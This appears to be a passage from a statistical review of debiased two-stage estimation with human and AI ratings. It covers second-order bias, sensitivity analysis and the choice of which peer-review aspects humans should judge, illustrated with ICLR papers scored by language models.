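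Van der Laan and colleagues propose efficient plug-in learning, which changes the outcome model instead of the pseudo-outcome. It extends the idea behind targeted maximum likelihood from a single number to a function. The analyst adjusts $\hat m$ until the weighted gaps between ratings and predictions average to roughly zero, both on their own and when multiplied by each of a growing collection of functions of the features. The correction term is then negligible, so the second stage can regress the adjusted predictions alone. In the running example, with 100 responses that look identical, lowering every prediction by 0.2 makes the gaps cancel. All 100 responses then get 0.6 instead of values from −5.6 to 2.4. The value 0.6 is exactly right here because the ten rated responses were typical. The adjusted predictions don't involve large weights, so their local averages vary much less. Van der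 Laan and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the method matches the efficiency of the doubly robust approach, and in their simulations it beat both that approach and the R-learner.

### When the target class is too simple

An analyst may restrict the second stage to straight lines or small trees so that people can understand the result, and the true reward function may not be in that class. The second assumption of Tan and colleagues then fails, because a fitted line can't converge to a curve. Foster and Syrgkanis's theorems still apply, with $f^*$ as the best function in the class. For the pseudo-outcomes here, orthogonality holds around every candidate function, even if the class doesn't contain the true one. First-stage error therefore still has only a second-order effect, and the analyst gets nearly the best function in the class.

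The line that best fits the rewards may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose that human review of short, medium and long responses is worth 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 after subtracting its cost, and that the three lengths are equally common. The least-squares line gives estimates of −0.1, 0.8 and 1.7. A developer who orders a review whenever the estimate is positive would skip the short responses, even though reviewing them is worthwhile. A line that gives 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 fits slightly worse but leads to the right decision for all three lengths.

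Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, prove that this can happen with flexible classes as well. For any neural network of fixed architecture, some true effect exists for which the best approximation leads to worse decisions than another network of the same architecture. Heavy regularisation has a similar effect, since it also keeps the fitted function from reaching the truth. They propose a second-stage loss that combines the two aims,

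$$(1-\gamma)\,E[(\tau(V)-f(V))^2] - \gamma\,E[\mathbb{1}\{f(V)>0\}\,\tau(V)],$$

where $\tau$ is the true benefit and $\gamma$ sets how much the decisions count. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary regression. At $\gamma = 1$ only the sign of f matters, and f no longer estimates the size of the benefit. In between, the fitted function gives up some accuracy far from zero, where the decision is clear, to get the sign right near zero.

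## When second-order error is still too large

Squaring a first-stage error makes it negligible only if the error is already fairly small. How small it must be depends on the sampling noise, the number of human ratings and the target.

### The thresholds in numbers

For the average squared prediction, the bias is the mean of $\delta^2$ and the sampling noise is of order $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of items with human judgements. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the bias and noise are about equal when the root-mean-square error of $\hat m$ is $N^{-1/4}$.

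| Human labels | Sampling noise | First-stage error at which bias equals noise | First-stage error at which bias is a quarter of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

When the bias is as large as the standard error, a 95% confidence interval contains the truth only about 83% of the time. Halving the first-stage error cuts the bias to a quarter of the standard error and raises coverage to 94%, so the table's last column is the safer goal. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for the pseudo-outcomes, but on a 0-to-1 scale it is usually less. In the running example, with $m = 0.6$ and yes-or-no outcomes, it is 0.59, so with 1,000 labels the bias already equals the standard error at a first-stage error of 0.136.

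The thresholds tighten as labels accumulate, so a model that has stopped improving can eventually fail to meet them. Suppose a linear model fails to capture a curve in the data, and its error stays at 0.08 however many papers it learns from. The bias then stays at 0.0064. This is a fifth of the noise with 1,000 labels but twice the noise with 100,000, and at that point the interval contains the true value less than half the time.

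Estimating a smooth function with error that shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$ requires the function to have more than $d/2$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of features. With 12 features that means more than six, which is a strong assumption about human taste. The requirement is slightly weaker for the average rating with an unknown labelling probability, because the bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model $m$ and the labelling probability $e$. If $m$ has $\beta$ derivatives and $e$ has $\gamma$, this product shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$ when $\beta\gamma > d^2/4$. With 12 features, if $m$ has four derivatives, $e$ needs more than nine.

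The condition on the first stage is looser when the target is a function. The error bound for an estimated reward function is of order $r_g + r_m^2$, so the first stage only has to reach the square root of the second stage's rate. If the reward has two derivatives in four context features, the second stage converges at $N^{-1/4}$, and a first-stage rate of $N^{-1/8}$ matches it. With 12 first-stage features, two derivatives are enough to reach that rate. With 10,000 labels, the first-stage error can be about 0.32 instead of 0.10, but only because the final error is already about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

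### A bias that always points down

The bias of the squared-prediction target, $-E[\delta^2 \mid V]$, is never positive, and its size depends on how hard the first-stage model is to fit. For a linear regression with p coefficients, fitted to n papers with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared first-stage error is roughly $\sigma^2 p/n$ when p is much smaller than n. With a noise variance of 0.09 and 800 papers, the reward is too low by about 0.002 for a model with 20 coefficients and by about 0.01 for one with 80. The bias therefore favours small subsets over large ones. It also disfavours an aspect of a paper that matters only in combination with others, because a model needs more data to learn such a pattern.

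A ranking is more sensitive to second-order bias than a single reward is. When an analyst evaluates two subsets on the same papers, most of the noise cancels, but the difference in bias remains. Suppose the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.1, and the true outcome typically misses their midpoint by 0.3. The difference between the two pseudo-outcomes then has a standard deviation of about $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, and its average over 1,000 papers has a standard error of about 0.002. First-stage errors of 0.08 and 0.05 shift the comparison by $0.0064 - 0.0025 = 0.0039$, or about two standard errors, although both first-stage errors are well below the table's limit of 0.178.

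Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. If the developer will go on to use the same fitted models, the corrected rewards measure the accuracy those models achieve, and it is right to penalise a subset that is hard to learn from. But Tan and colleagues use their prediction model as a stand-in for a human decision-maker, who may be able to use a judgement that a regression on a few thousand papers can't. In that case, the penalty reflects the model's limitations. The penalty is also misleading if much more training data will arrive later.

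Because the error's sign is known, each learner's corrected reward is, on average, a lower bound on the true reward. An analyst can therefore try several learners for each subset and keep the highest result. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the analyst should choose the learner using one set of held-out papers and compute the reward on another.

Noise alone can also make rankings wrong. Tan and colleagues simulated three types of cases, each with a different factor most worth asking about, and estimated the reward of every factor as a function of the AI signal. With 32,000 cases, their rule picked the right factor less than half the time. When they subtracted the average pseudo-outcome across candidate factors before the second-stage regression, it was right 99% of the time. Subtracting a common average does not change the differences in bias between candidates,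 so the obstacle in that simulation was second-stage noise, not first-stage bias.

### When few items have labels

Human ratings cost much more than AI scores, so the labelling probability $e$ often shrinks as a dataset grows. Statisticians call this decaying overlap. For example, if a developer scores a million responses instead of 10,000 but still pays for only 1,000 human ratings, $e$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

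With the true nuisance functions, the variance of the estimated average rating is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\{\mathrm{Var}(m(X)) + E\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)}\right]\right\},$$

where $\sigma^2(X)$ is the variance of the ratings among responses with features X. If every response has the same chance of a rating, the second term equals the average noise variance divided by the number of ratings, $Ne$. Scoring more responses shrinks the first term and leaves this one alone. For an average rating, the number to look up in the table is therefore the number of ratings and not the number of responses.

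Unequal probabilities increase the noise term further, because the average of $1/e$ exceeds 1 divided by the average of $e$. In the earlier example, the developer sent raters 2% of the high-scoring responses and 18% of the low-scoring ones. The average of $1/e$ is then 27.8, compared with 10 if the developer had sent 10% of all responses. For the noise term, those 1,000 ratings are equivalent to only about 360 evenly spread ones.

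Errors in $\hat e$ also matter more when probabilities are small, because the correction leaves a fraction $1 - e/\hat e$ of the outcome model's error. Overestimating $e$ by 0.01 leaves 2% of that error when $e$ is 0.5, but 50% when $e$ is 0.01.

No estimator can avoid this in general. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, study the closely related problem of estimating the effect of a yes-or-no treatment. Let $\nu$ be the smallest variance of the treatment among people with the same features, which is close to $e$ when $e$ is small. They prove that the worst-case bias of any method grows like $1/\nu$ for given errors in the nuisance functions, while the noise grows like $1/\sqrt\nu$. If $e$ falls to a tenth of its value, the bias can be ten times as large and the noise about three times.

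Setting a floor under $\hat e$, also called clipping, trades some of this noise for first-order bias. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the outcome model. Take 10,000 responses with identical features, $e = 0.01$, $m = 0.6$ and a floor of 0.05:

| Error of the outcome model | Standard error without clipping | Bias with clipping | Standard error with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
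| 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

Clipping roughly triples the typical error with the poor outcome model but cuts it by more than half with the good one. Even with the good model, an ordinary confidence interval would be misleading because the bias exceeds the standard error. A developer who controls the sampling can do better by giving every kind of response a known probability of being rated, with a lower limit that is not too small. Knowing $e$ removes the bias in the average rating, and the lower limit keeps the weights moderate.

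### When the judgement itself decides who is judged

Everything so far assumes that ratings are missing at random, which volunteered ratings can easily violate. Write $m_1(X)$ for the average rating among rated responses and $m_0(X)$ for the average that people would give the unrated ones. The true mean is $e\,m_1 + (1-e)\,m_0$. The outcome model learns $m_1$, because it only ever sees rated responses. The correction averages the gaps between ratings and predictions, also among rated responses, and these average zero. So the estimate is $m_1$, and its bias is

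$$(1-e)(m_1 - m_0).$$

This bias is first-order in the gap between the two groups. It does not depend on $\delta$, so orthogonality, which squares $\delta$, does not reduce it. Suppose a tenth of users rate the responses they get. They accept 50%, while the other users would have accepted 70% of otherwise identical responses. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.50, but the true rate across all users is 0.68. More data and better models would make the analyst more certain of 0.50 without moving the estimate closer to 0.68.

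The data can't reveal the problem either. Oprescu and colleagues make this point about hidden confounding, the same difficulty in treatment effects. Their response is sensitivity analysis, which asks how far the answer could move if the assumption failed by a stated amount. They measure the failure with the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Applied to ratings, let $e(x,y)$ be the chance that somebody rates a response with features x that deserves the rating y. The model requires

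$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,y)/(1-e(x,y))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda.$$

At $\Lambda = 1$, the ratings are missing at random. At $\Lambda = 2$, the rating a response would get can double or halve its odds of being rated.

For a given $\Lambda$, the highest possible average among unrated responses is a weighted mean of $m_1$, with weight $1/\Lambda$, and the average of the top $1/(\Lambda+1)$ share of the observed ratings, with weight $1 - 1/\Lambda$. The lowest possible average uses the bottom share instead. With yes-or-no ratings, $m_1 = 0.6$ and $\Lambda = 2$, the top third of the ratings are all acceptances, so the upper limit for unrated responses is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8$. If people rated a tenth of the responses, the overall acceptance rate is at most $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.78$.

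| $\Lambda$ | Possible acceptance rate, 10% rated | Possible acceptance rate, 50% rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.70 |

Orthogonality still has a job here, because the limits depend on fitted models too. If $\rho_+$ is the upper limit for unrated responses and $R_+$ is a transformed rating whose mean among rated responses is $\rho_+$, the pseudo-outcome of Oprescu and colleagues becomes

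$$\hat\phi_+ = LY + (1-L)\hat\rho_+ + \frac{(1-\hat e)L}{\hat e}\,(\hat R_+ - \hat\rho_+).$$

At $\Lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary pseudo-outcome for the average rating. For larger $\Lambda$, errors in the fitted models affect the limits of the range only at second order. The width of the range comes from $\Lambda$, so better models do not narrow it.

Choosing $\Lambda$ is a judgement call. Oprescu and colleagues mention two ways to inform it. An analyst can leave out a recorded feature, see how large a $\Lambda$ its absence would require, and ask whether an unrecorded factor is likely to matter as much. Or the analyst can find the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the conclusion fails. In the example with 10% rated, a claim that people would accept most responses fails once $\Lambda$ reaches about 1.28. That is a small margin for volunteered ratings, where annoyance plausibly drives people to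 click.

A developer can use a randomised audit to check whether rated and unrated responses with the same features differ in acceptance rate. The developer draws some unrated responses at random and pays people to judge them. With yes-or-no ratings and acceptance near 60%, about 190 audited responses give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1. If there is a gap, the developer can still train $\hat m$ on the volunteered ratings, but take the correction only from a random sample whose labelling probability is known. The volunteers' bias then makes $\hat m$ less accurate without biasing the estimated average. This works only if the raters judge all the responses assigned to them, since skipping the tedious ones would reintroduce selection bias.

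When people review only selected factors, Tan and colleagues also recommend random audits, in which people judge every factor of a small share of items. One reason is that AI errors tend to recur across items, so a mistake on a factor that nobody checks could persist for a long time. The other is that the rule for choosing which factors people judge also determines what future training data contain, and the audits keep adding complete cases.

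### The limit when nothing else is known

Without further assumptions, no formula can remove the second-order error as well. Suppose that $\hat m = 0.6$ for every response, and consider two possible worlds. In the first, people accept every response with probability 0.6. In the second, the responses fall into a huge number of tiny groups, and each group's acceptance probability is 0.5 or 0.7, chosen at random with equal chance. If no group contains more than one rated response, each rating is independently an acceptance with probability 0.6, so the data have the same distribution in both worlds. Yet the average of $m^2$ is 0.36 in the first world and 0.37 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.005 in one of them. This is half of $\delta^2$, where $\delta = 0.1$ is the error of $\hat m$ in the second world.

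Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, turn this kind of argument into theorems. The analyst gets a first-stage estimate and fresh data, and knows nothing about the truth except that it lies within some distance of the estimate. "Structure-agnostic" means that the analyst assumes no smoothness or sparsity. One of their targets is the sum of squares of an unknown function's coefficients, each observed with noise. When the squared first-stage error is larger than $1/n$, the usual case, every method has a worst-case error of at least a constant times

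$$\|\delta\|^2 + n^{-1/2}.$$

The standard correction, which has the same form as $2Y\hat m - \hat m^2$, attains this bound up to a constant. The expected covariance of treatment and outcome given the features is a target with two nuisance functions, so its bound contains the product of their two errors instead of the square. The first-order correction is as good as possible for this target too.

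*Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) extends the theory to average treatment effects, which have the same structure as an average rating with an unknown labelling probability. Their later paper, *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (2025), covers targets that are linear in an unknown function.

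These worst-case results mean that any guarantee of an error smaller than $\|\delta\|^2$ must rely on a further assumption, which is worth identifying. The error in a particular dataset may still be smaller, since real rating functions probably don't flip at random between neighbouring responses.

### What further structure buys

The classical choice is to assume smoothness. If neighbouring responses have similar acceptance rates, the ratings around each point contain information about $\delta^2$, and a higher-order estimator subtracts an estimate of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe such an estimator for a sum of squared coefficients. It multiplies two independent noisy readings of each of the first $T$ coefficients. The mean of each product is the squared coefficient, so this part is unbiased, and the estimator applies the ordinary first-order correction to the rest. A larger $T$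 removes more bias but adds more noise. With a suitable $T$, the estimator reaches the $n^{-1/2}$ rate when the function has more than $d/4$ derivatives, rather than more than $d/2$. For 12 features, this means more than three derivatives rather than more than six.

However, the right T can depend on how smooth the function is, which the analyst doesn't know. In *Improved Debiased Machine Learning through Optimization and Calibration*, van der Laan (2026) notes that higher-order methods also require choosing basis functions or bandwidths, with little practical guidance on how to do so, and can be sensitive to those choices when there are many features. This rules out higher-order methods for most people who feed text embeddings to a first-stage model.

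*Orthogonal Machine Learning* (Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik, 2018) uses the distribution of the noise instead. It calls an estimating equation k-th order orthogonal if all its derivatives in the nuisance functions, up to order k, average zero at the true functions. The first-stage error then only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/(2k+2)}$. Moving from first-order to second-order orthogonality relaxes this rate from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/6}$, which raises the threshold from 0.18 to 0.32 at 1,000 observations and from 0.10 to 0.22 at 10,000.

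They build such equations for the partially linear model,

$$Y = \theta T + f(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad T = g(X) + \eta,$$

where T could be the length of a response and $\theta$ the effect of length on its rating. The construction works if and only if the noise $\eta$ is not Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, any equation that is flat in the nuisance functions to second order is also flat in $\theta$, so it can't locate $\theta$. In a simulation of random price discounts with 5,000 observations and 1,000 features, 100 of which mattered, the true effect was 3. Ordinary orthogonal estimates averaged 2.78 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so the bias was ten times the noise. The second-order estimates averaged 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.032.

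Jin and colleagues proved that when the noise is Gaussian, no method can improve on second-order error by more than logarithmic factors, even if the analyst knows the noise distribution exactly. For non-Gaussian noise that is independent of the features, they give estimators with an error of order $\epsilon^r + n^{-1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the first-stage error and r can exceed 2 if a certain measure of the noise's shape is not zero. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, moving from r = 2 to r = 3 lowers the first term from 0.09 to 0.027. But they also prove that the ordinary correction is already optimal for a yes-or-no treatment. Because a label indicator is a yes-or-no variable, these estimators offer little for estimating an average rating. They may help with questions about a continuous feature such as length.

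Calibrated debiasing weakens a different requirement, that the product of the errors in $m$ and $e$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The usual confidence interval needs this when the analyst estimates both, so it can fail if one model is badly wrong, even though the estimate still converges to the truth. Van der Laan adds one step between cross-fitting and correction. The analyst fits a non-decreasing step function from the predictions of $\hat m$ to the actual ratings, and does the same for the inverse labelling probabilities. If people accept only 60% of the rated responses for which the model predicts 0.8, the step function changes 0.8 to 0.6. Among rated responses with the same adjusted prediction, the gaps between rating and prediction then average zero, which removes the part of the product bias that varies with the predictions.

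Van der Laan proves that the estimate is approximately normal when either model converges faster than $n^{-1/4}$, even if the other converges very slowly or to the wrong function. For smooth functions, it is enough that the smoother of the two has more than $d/2$ derivatives. The proof also requires, roughly, that the better model's predictions capture whatever part of the other model's error would still cause bias. If one model may be converging to the wrong function, the confidence interval should come from a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled data. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same goal with a higher-order correction, which van der Laan says requires careful tuning of a two-dimensional smoother.

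These results rely on the extra condition, so they don't contradict the lower bounds. Calibration doesn't help when $e$ is known, because the average rating is then already unbiased. Calibration also doesn't remove the $-\delta^2$ term in the squared prediction.

### Checks an analyst can run

To use the thresholds, the analyst needs some idea of $\delta$, and two independent ratings of the same response can provide it. On held-out responses, the product $(Y_1 - \hat m)(Y_2 - \hat m)$ averages $\delta^2$ plus the variation in quality that the recorded features miss, because the two raters' errors are independent and their product averages to zero. Apart from sampling error, the average is therefore an upper bound on the mean of $\delta^2$. With yes-or-no ratings and 1,000 double-rated responses, its standard error is about 0.008. That is small enough to tell whether the bias could be near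 the table's 0.032, but too large to confirm that the bias is tiny.

A learning curve can estimate the remaining bias without extra ratings. The analyst refits the first stage on half the training papers and recomputes the corrected reward on the same held-out papers. Suppose the corrected reward is 0.320 with 800 training papers and 0.310 with 400. If the first-stage error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, halving the data doubles the second-order bias, so the remaining bias is about 0.010. If the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the remaining bias is about 0.024. When the curves for two subsets are still rising at different rates, their ranking may change with more training papers.

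Tan and colleagues suggest comparing simple and flexible models before relying on a linear rule in a new field. In their peer-review data, the average prediction error of a rule based on the corrected rewards was within 0.02 points of that of the linear rules, and ridge regression did about as well as boosted trees, which suggests the structure is roughly linear. A large gap between the simple and flexible models would suggest that the linear model has an error that more data won't remove.

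For an average rating, the analyst should look at the largest pseudo-outcomes. In one of van der Laan's simulated datasets, 98% of the pseudo-outcomes lay between about −3.2 and 3.1, but the extremes were −16 and 14. If a handful of responses with such extreme values noticeably change the estimate, the normal approximation behind the confidence interval is doubtful. The analyst can also sum the weights $1/\hat e$ of the rated responses, square that sum, and divide it by the sum of the squared weights. For the developer's 1,000 uneven ratings this gives 360, the same figure as before.

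We can use the AI signal to test $\hat e$ because we know its true average. Averaging $LA/\hat e$ over all 10,000 responses should give the judge's mean score, both overall and within each type of request. If it doesn't, $\hat e$ is wrong, and the error probably affects the human ratings too. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because annoyed users can distort the weighted average of the human ratings without changing the judge's. Only ratings of randomly chosen responses would reveal that distortion.

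## Choosing which human judgements to collect

Tan and colleagues designed the squared-prediction reward to choose the few factors of a document that a person should judge after an AI system has scored all of them. Their test case is peer review, where expert time is scarce. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its latest round, about four each.

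### Why the reward is a squared prediction

Once a person has judged the factors in S, the best prediction of the overall score under squared error is the conditional mean, $m_S = E[Y \mid A, H_S]$. The context V is some summary of the AI signal. Among papers in the same context, the law of total variance splits the variation in Y into what this prediction misses and what it captures:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid V=v) = E[(Y-m_S)^2\mid V=v] + \mathrm{Var}(m_S\mid V=v).$$

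The left side is the same whichever factors the person judges, so the subset with the smallest prediction error is the one whose predictions vary most. The variance of the predictions is $R_S(v) - (E[Y\mid V=v])^2$, where $R_S(v) = E[m_S^2\mid V=v]$. The subtracted term is also the same for every subset, so a subset with a larger $R_S(v)$ has a smaller prediction error.

Suppose a group of papers has the same AI scores and an average overall score of 5. Without a human judgement, the prediction is 5 for every paper, and the average squared prediction is 25. If a judgement of rigour moves the prediction to 6 for half the papers and 4 for the rest, the average squared prediction rises to 26 and the mean squared error falls by 1. If a judgement of clarity moves it only to 5.2 for half and 4.8 for the rest, the average squared prediction rises to 25.04 and the error falls by 0.04.

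If V is the whole AI signal, each paper can get its own subset. If V is empty, every paper gets the same one.

### Relevance times what the AI leaves unexplained

Under a linear model the reward has a closed form. Write $H_S^\perp = H_S - E[H_S\mid A]$ for the part of the human judgements that the AI signal can't predict. The best prediction is then

$$m_S = E[Y\mid A] + \beta_S^\top H_S^\perp,$$

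where $\beta_S$ contains the regression coefficients of the chosen judgements. Squaring this and averaging removes the cross term, because $H_S^\perp$ averages zero for any given AI signal. What remains is

$$R_S = E\big[E[Y\mid A]^2\big] + \beta_S^\top\,\mathrm{Var}(H_S^\perp)\,\beta_S.$$

The first term is what the AI signal achieves alone. For a single factor j, the second term is $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_j^\perp)$, the factor's predictive relevance multiplied by the variation in the human judgement that the AI signal does not explain. For their linear rules, Tan and colleagues also assume that the best subset does not depend on the AI signal, so they use one subset for all papers.

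To be worth collecting, a human judgement needs to both affect the overall score substantially and be hard for the AI to predict. A rigour judgement with a coefficient of 3 and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.2 is worth 3² × 0.2² = 0.36. A clarity judgement with the same coefficient is worth only 0.0225 if the AI predicts it to within 0.05. A formatting judgement with a coefficient of 0.5 is also worth 0.0225, even if the AI can barely predict it and the unexplained standard deviation is 0.3.

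Disagreement between the AI and people doesn't measure how much a human judgement would add. If an AI system scores rigour exactly 0.3 too high on every paper, it always disagrees with people, but a regression can subtract the 0.3, so asking a person adds no information.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) combines similar quantities in an earlier rule for image classifiers that can ask a person about features of a picture. The rule adds a measure of uncertainty about the feature to a measure of its influence on the prediction and subtracts the cost of asking, with weights tuned on validation data. Because it uses a sum, it can rank a feature highly for uncertainty alone, even if the feature has no influence on the prediction. Tan and colleagues instead derive a product, which is zero when the influence is zero and has no weights to tune.

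### The peer-review experiment

The data are 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, 1,417 from 2019 and 1,991 from 2021. (The 2020 reviews used a different rating scale.) GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the papers on ten aspects, although GPT-4.1 scored only 1,995 of them because of cost. A language model then read the reviews and recorded what each reviewer thought of each aspect. The target Y is the average score from a paper's reviewers, usually three or four. In the main results, the human judgements are averages over the same reviewers.

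Tan and colleagues split the papers at random 20 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split they learned a selection rule, revealed the human judgements on the selected aspects, and predicted the overall score from these and the AI signal. They used a model of human judgements given AI scores to fill in judgements on aspects nobody was asked about. The table gives the mean absolute error on test papers, in points on the 1-to-10 scale, with three aspects selected and ridge regression used for prediction.

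| Human judgements used | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Three at random | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Three with the largest coefficients | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| Three with the largest predicted disagreement | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
| Three by estimated reward, given the paper's AI signal | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.522 |
| Three by estimated reward, same for all papers | 0.475 | 0.486 | 0.521 |
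| Three by the linear reward | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| Fixed list of three | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| All ten, without the AI signal | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

With three aspects, the linear rule comes within 0.013 points of the full human benchmark for every language model, and slightly beats it for GPT-5-mini. It can beat the benchmark because the benchmark leaves out the AI signal. Choosing aspects by coefficient size alone does worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Collecting a judgement with a large coefficient adds little if the judgement hardly varies once the AI signal is known.

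With three aspects, the linear rule and the fixed list had identical errors because both selected the rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance in every split. With two aspects, the rule always chose rigour and usually originality, and was never significantly better than the fixed list. When Tan and colleagues trained on 2019 papers and tested on 2021 papers, the fixed list was better by up to 0.013 points because the rule more often picked significance instead of originality.

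A programme chair might well have written the same list without any data. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, asks its reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the three selected aspects fall under all of these except clarity. The method's advantage is that it found the list from data, while the plausible-sounding alternatives in the table did not. This advantage would matter more in a field with less settled criteria.

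The pattern also holds for accept-or-reject decisions. With the AI signal alone, models ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 67% to 81% of the time. The figure was 87% to 91% with three selected aspects added, and 86% to 88% with all ten human judgements and no AI signal. The reviewers' average score reached about 96%.

### Newer AI reviewers

GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that ICLR had rejected when it was asked directly for a verdict. Stronger models discriminate better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, and all three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. None of the models' scores separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, although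 the human scores did, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33. Gemini also gave higher scores than human reviewers in every category. A regression can correct a general shift like Gemini's, but it can't recover a distinction that is missing from the scores, such as the one between talks and posters.

In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely (0.882) than the humans agreed with each other (0.835). But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues had 504 papers rewritten in confident and in hesitant language with the content unchanged, the model scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. This sensitivity to tone can affect selective review, which still uses the AI signal for the seven aspects that nobody checks.

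ICLR had published the 2019 and 2021 reviews years before GPT-5-mini appeared, so the model's scores may partly reflect memory of how the papers fared. Both 2026 studies guard against this by using models whose training data predate the outcomes. If memory helped the older models, new papers would need more human judgements than the table suggests.

### Why choosing paper by paper did worse

The context-dependent rule could in principle match any fixed list by choosing the same aspects every time. But it has to estimate ten reward functions of the AI signal from about 2,700 training papers, and errors in these estimates lead it to choose the wrong aspects. With two or three aspects, its error was 0.010 to 0.028 points higher than the linear rule's.

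Tan and colleagues also tried a much coarser context. They sorted papers into theoretical, empirical and mixed by counting words such as "theorem" and "dataset", and computed the linear reward within each group. With two aspects to choose, this grouped rule picked significance instead of originality for theory papers in all 20 splits with GPT-5-mini, but in only 3 of 20 with GPT-4.1. That choice makes some sense, but grouping hardly improved the predictions. The grouped rule was significantly better than the fixed list in 2 of 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 12.

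Chauhan and colleagues found the opposite with images. On photographs of birds and on chest and knee X-rays, choosing questions case by case clearly beat a fixed order within the first five questions. Part of the reason may be that an image can show which features the classifier can't determine. If a bird's wings are closed, for example, their shape is hidden, so it is worth asking about wing shape for that bird. A single AI score for a paper's originality gives much less indication of whether the AI is likely to be wrong about that paper. Chauhan and colleagues' rule also uses the earlier answers to choose each question, whereas Tan and colleagues choose the whole subset at once.

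### Centring across candidates

The pseudo-outcome for factor j, $2Y\hat m_j - \hat m_j^2$, equals $Y^2 - (Y-\hat m_j)^2$. The first term is the same for every factor and much larger than the differences that matter. Take one paper that scored 7 and another that scored 4, with these predictions:

| | Prediction with factor 1 | Prediction with factor 2 | Pseudo-outcomes | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
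| Paper scoring 7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 48.75 and 48.00 | +0.375 and −0.375 |
| Paper scoring 4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 15.64 and 15.96 | −0.16 and +0.16 |

The pseudo-outcomes differ by more than 30 between papers but by less than 1 between factors, so a second-stage regression on the uncentred values mostly predicts which papers score highly. Centring subtracts each paper's average pseudo-outcome across the candidate factors before the regression. Within a paper, this subtracts the same amount from every factor, so the true ranking of the factors doesn't change.

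Ladhania, Spiess and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Assignment to One of Many Treatment Arms*, use the same principle to choose among many treatments. Each person in their data received only one treatment, so the researchers have to predict the common part from the person's features and subtract the prediction. Tan and colleagues have a pseudo-outcome for every factor of every training paper, so they can subtract the actual average.

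The simulations tested when a context-dependent rule helps, using eight factors and three equally common types. The AI signal carried no information about one important factor, and that factor depended on the type. The signal also revealed the type, so a good rule could use it to select the missing factor for human judgement. The table shows the mean squared error when a rule can select one factor.

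| Rule | 500 training cases | 4,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same factor for every case | 6.68 | 6.45 | 6.46 |
| Context-dependent, not centred | 7.14 | 6.82 | 6.34 |
| Context-dependent, centred | 6.40 | 4.97 | 4.57 |
| Best possible context-dependent choice | 4.73 | 4.56 | 4.55 |

The context-dependent rule needed about 500 cases to overtake the linear rule with centring, and about 32,000 without it. At 32,000 cases, the centred rule's error was within 0.03 of that of the best possible choice, while the uncentred rule's was 1.79 above it.

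Either kind of error in the convergence theorem's bound could have caused the uncentred rule's failure, but first-stage error can account for at most about a fifth of the gap between that rule and the best possible choice at 4,000 cases. Centring closed the rest of the gap, and it can't change how first-stage bias ranks the factors. An analyst in this position would gain little from a better outcome model but a lot from a less noisy second stage. Even a crude second stage can be enough, since a linear rule computed separately for each of the three types overtook the single linear rule with only 125 to 250 cases.

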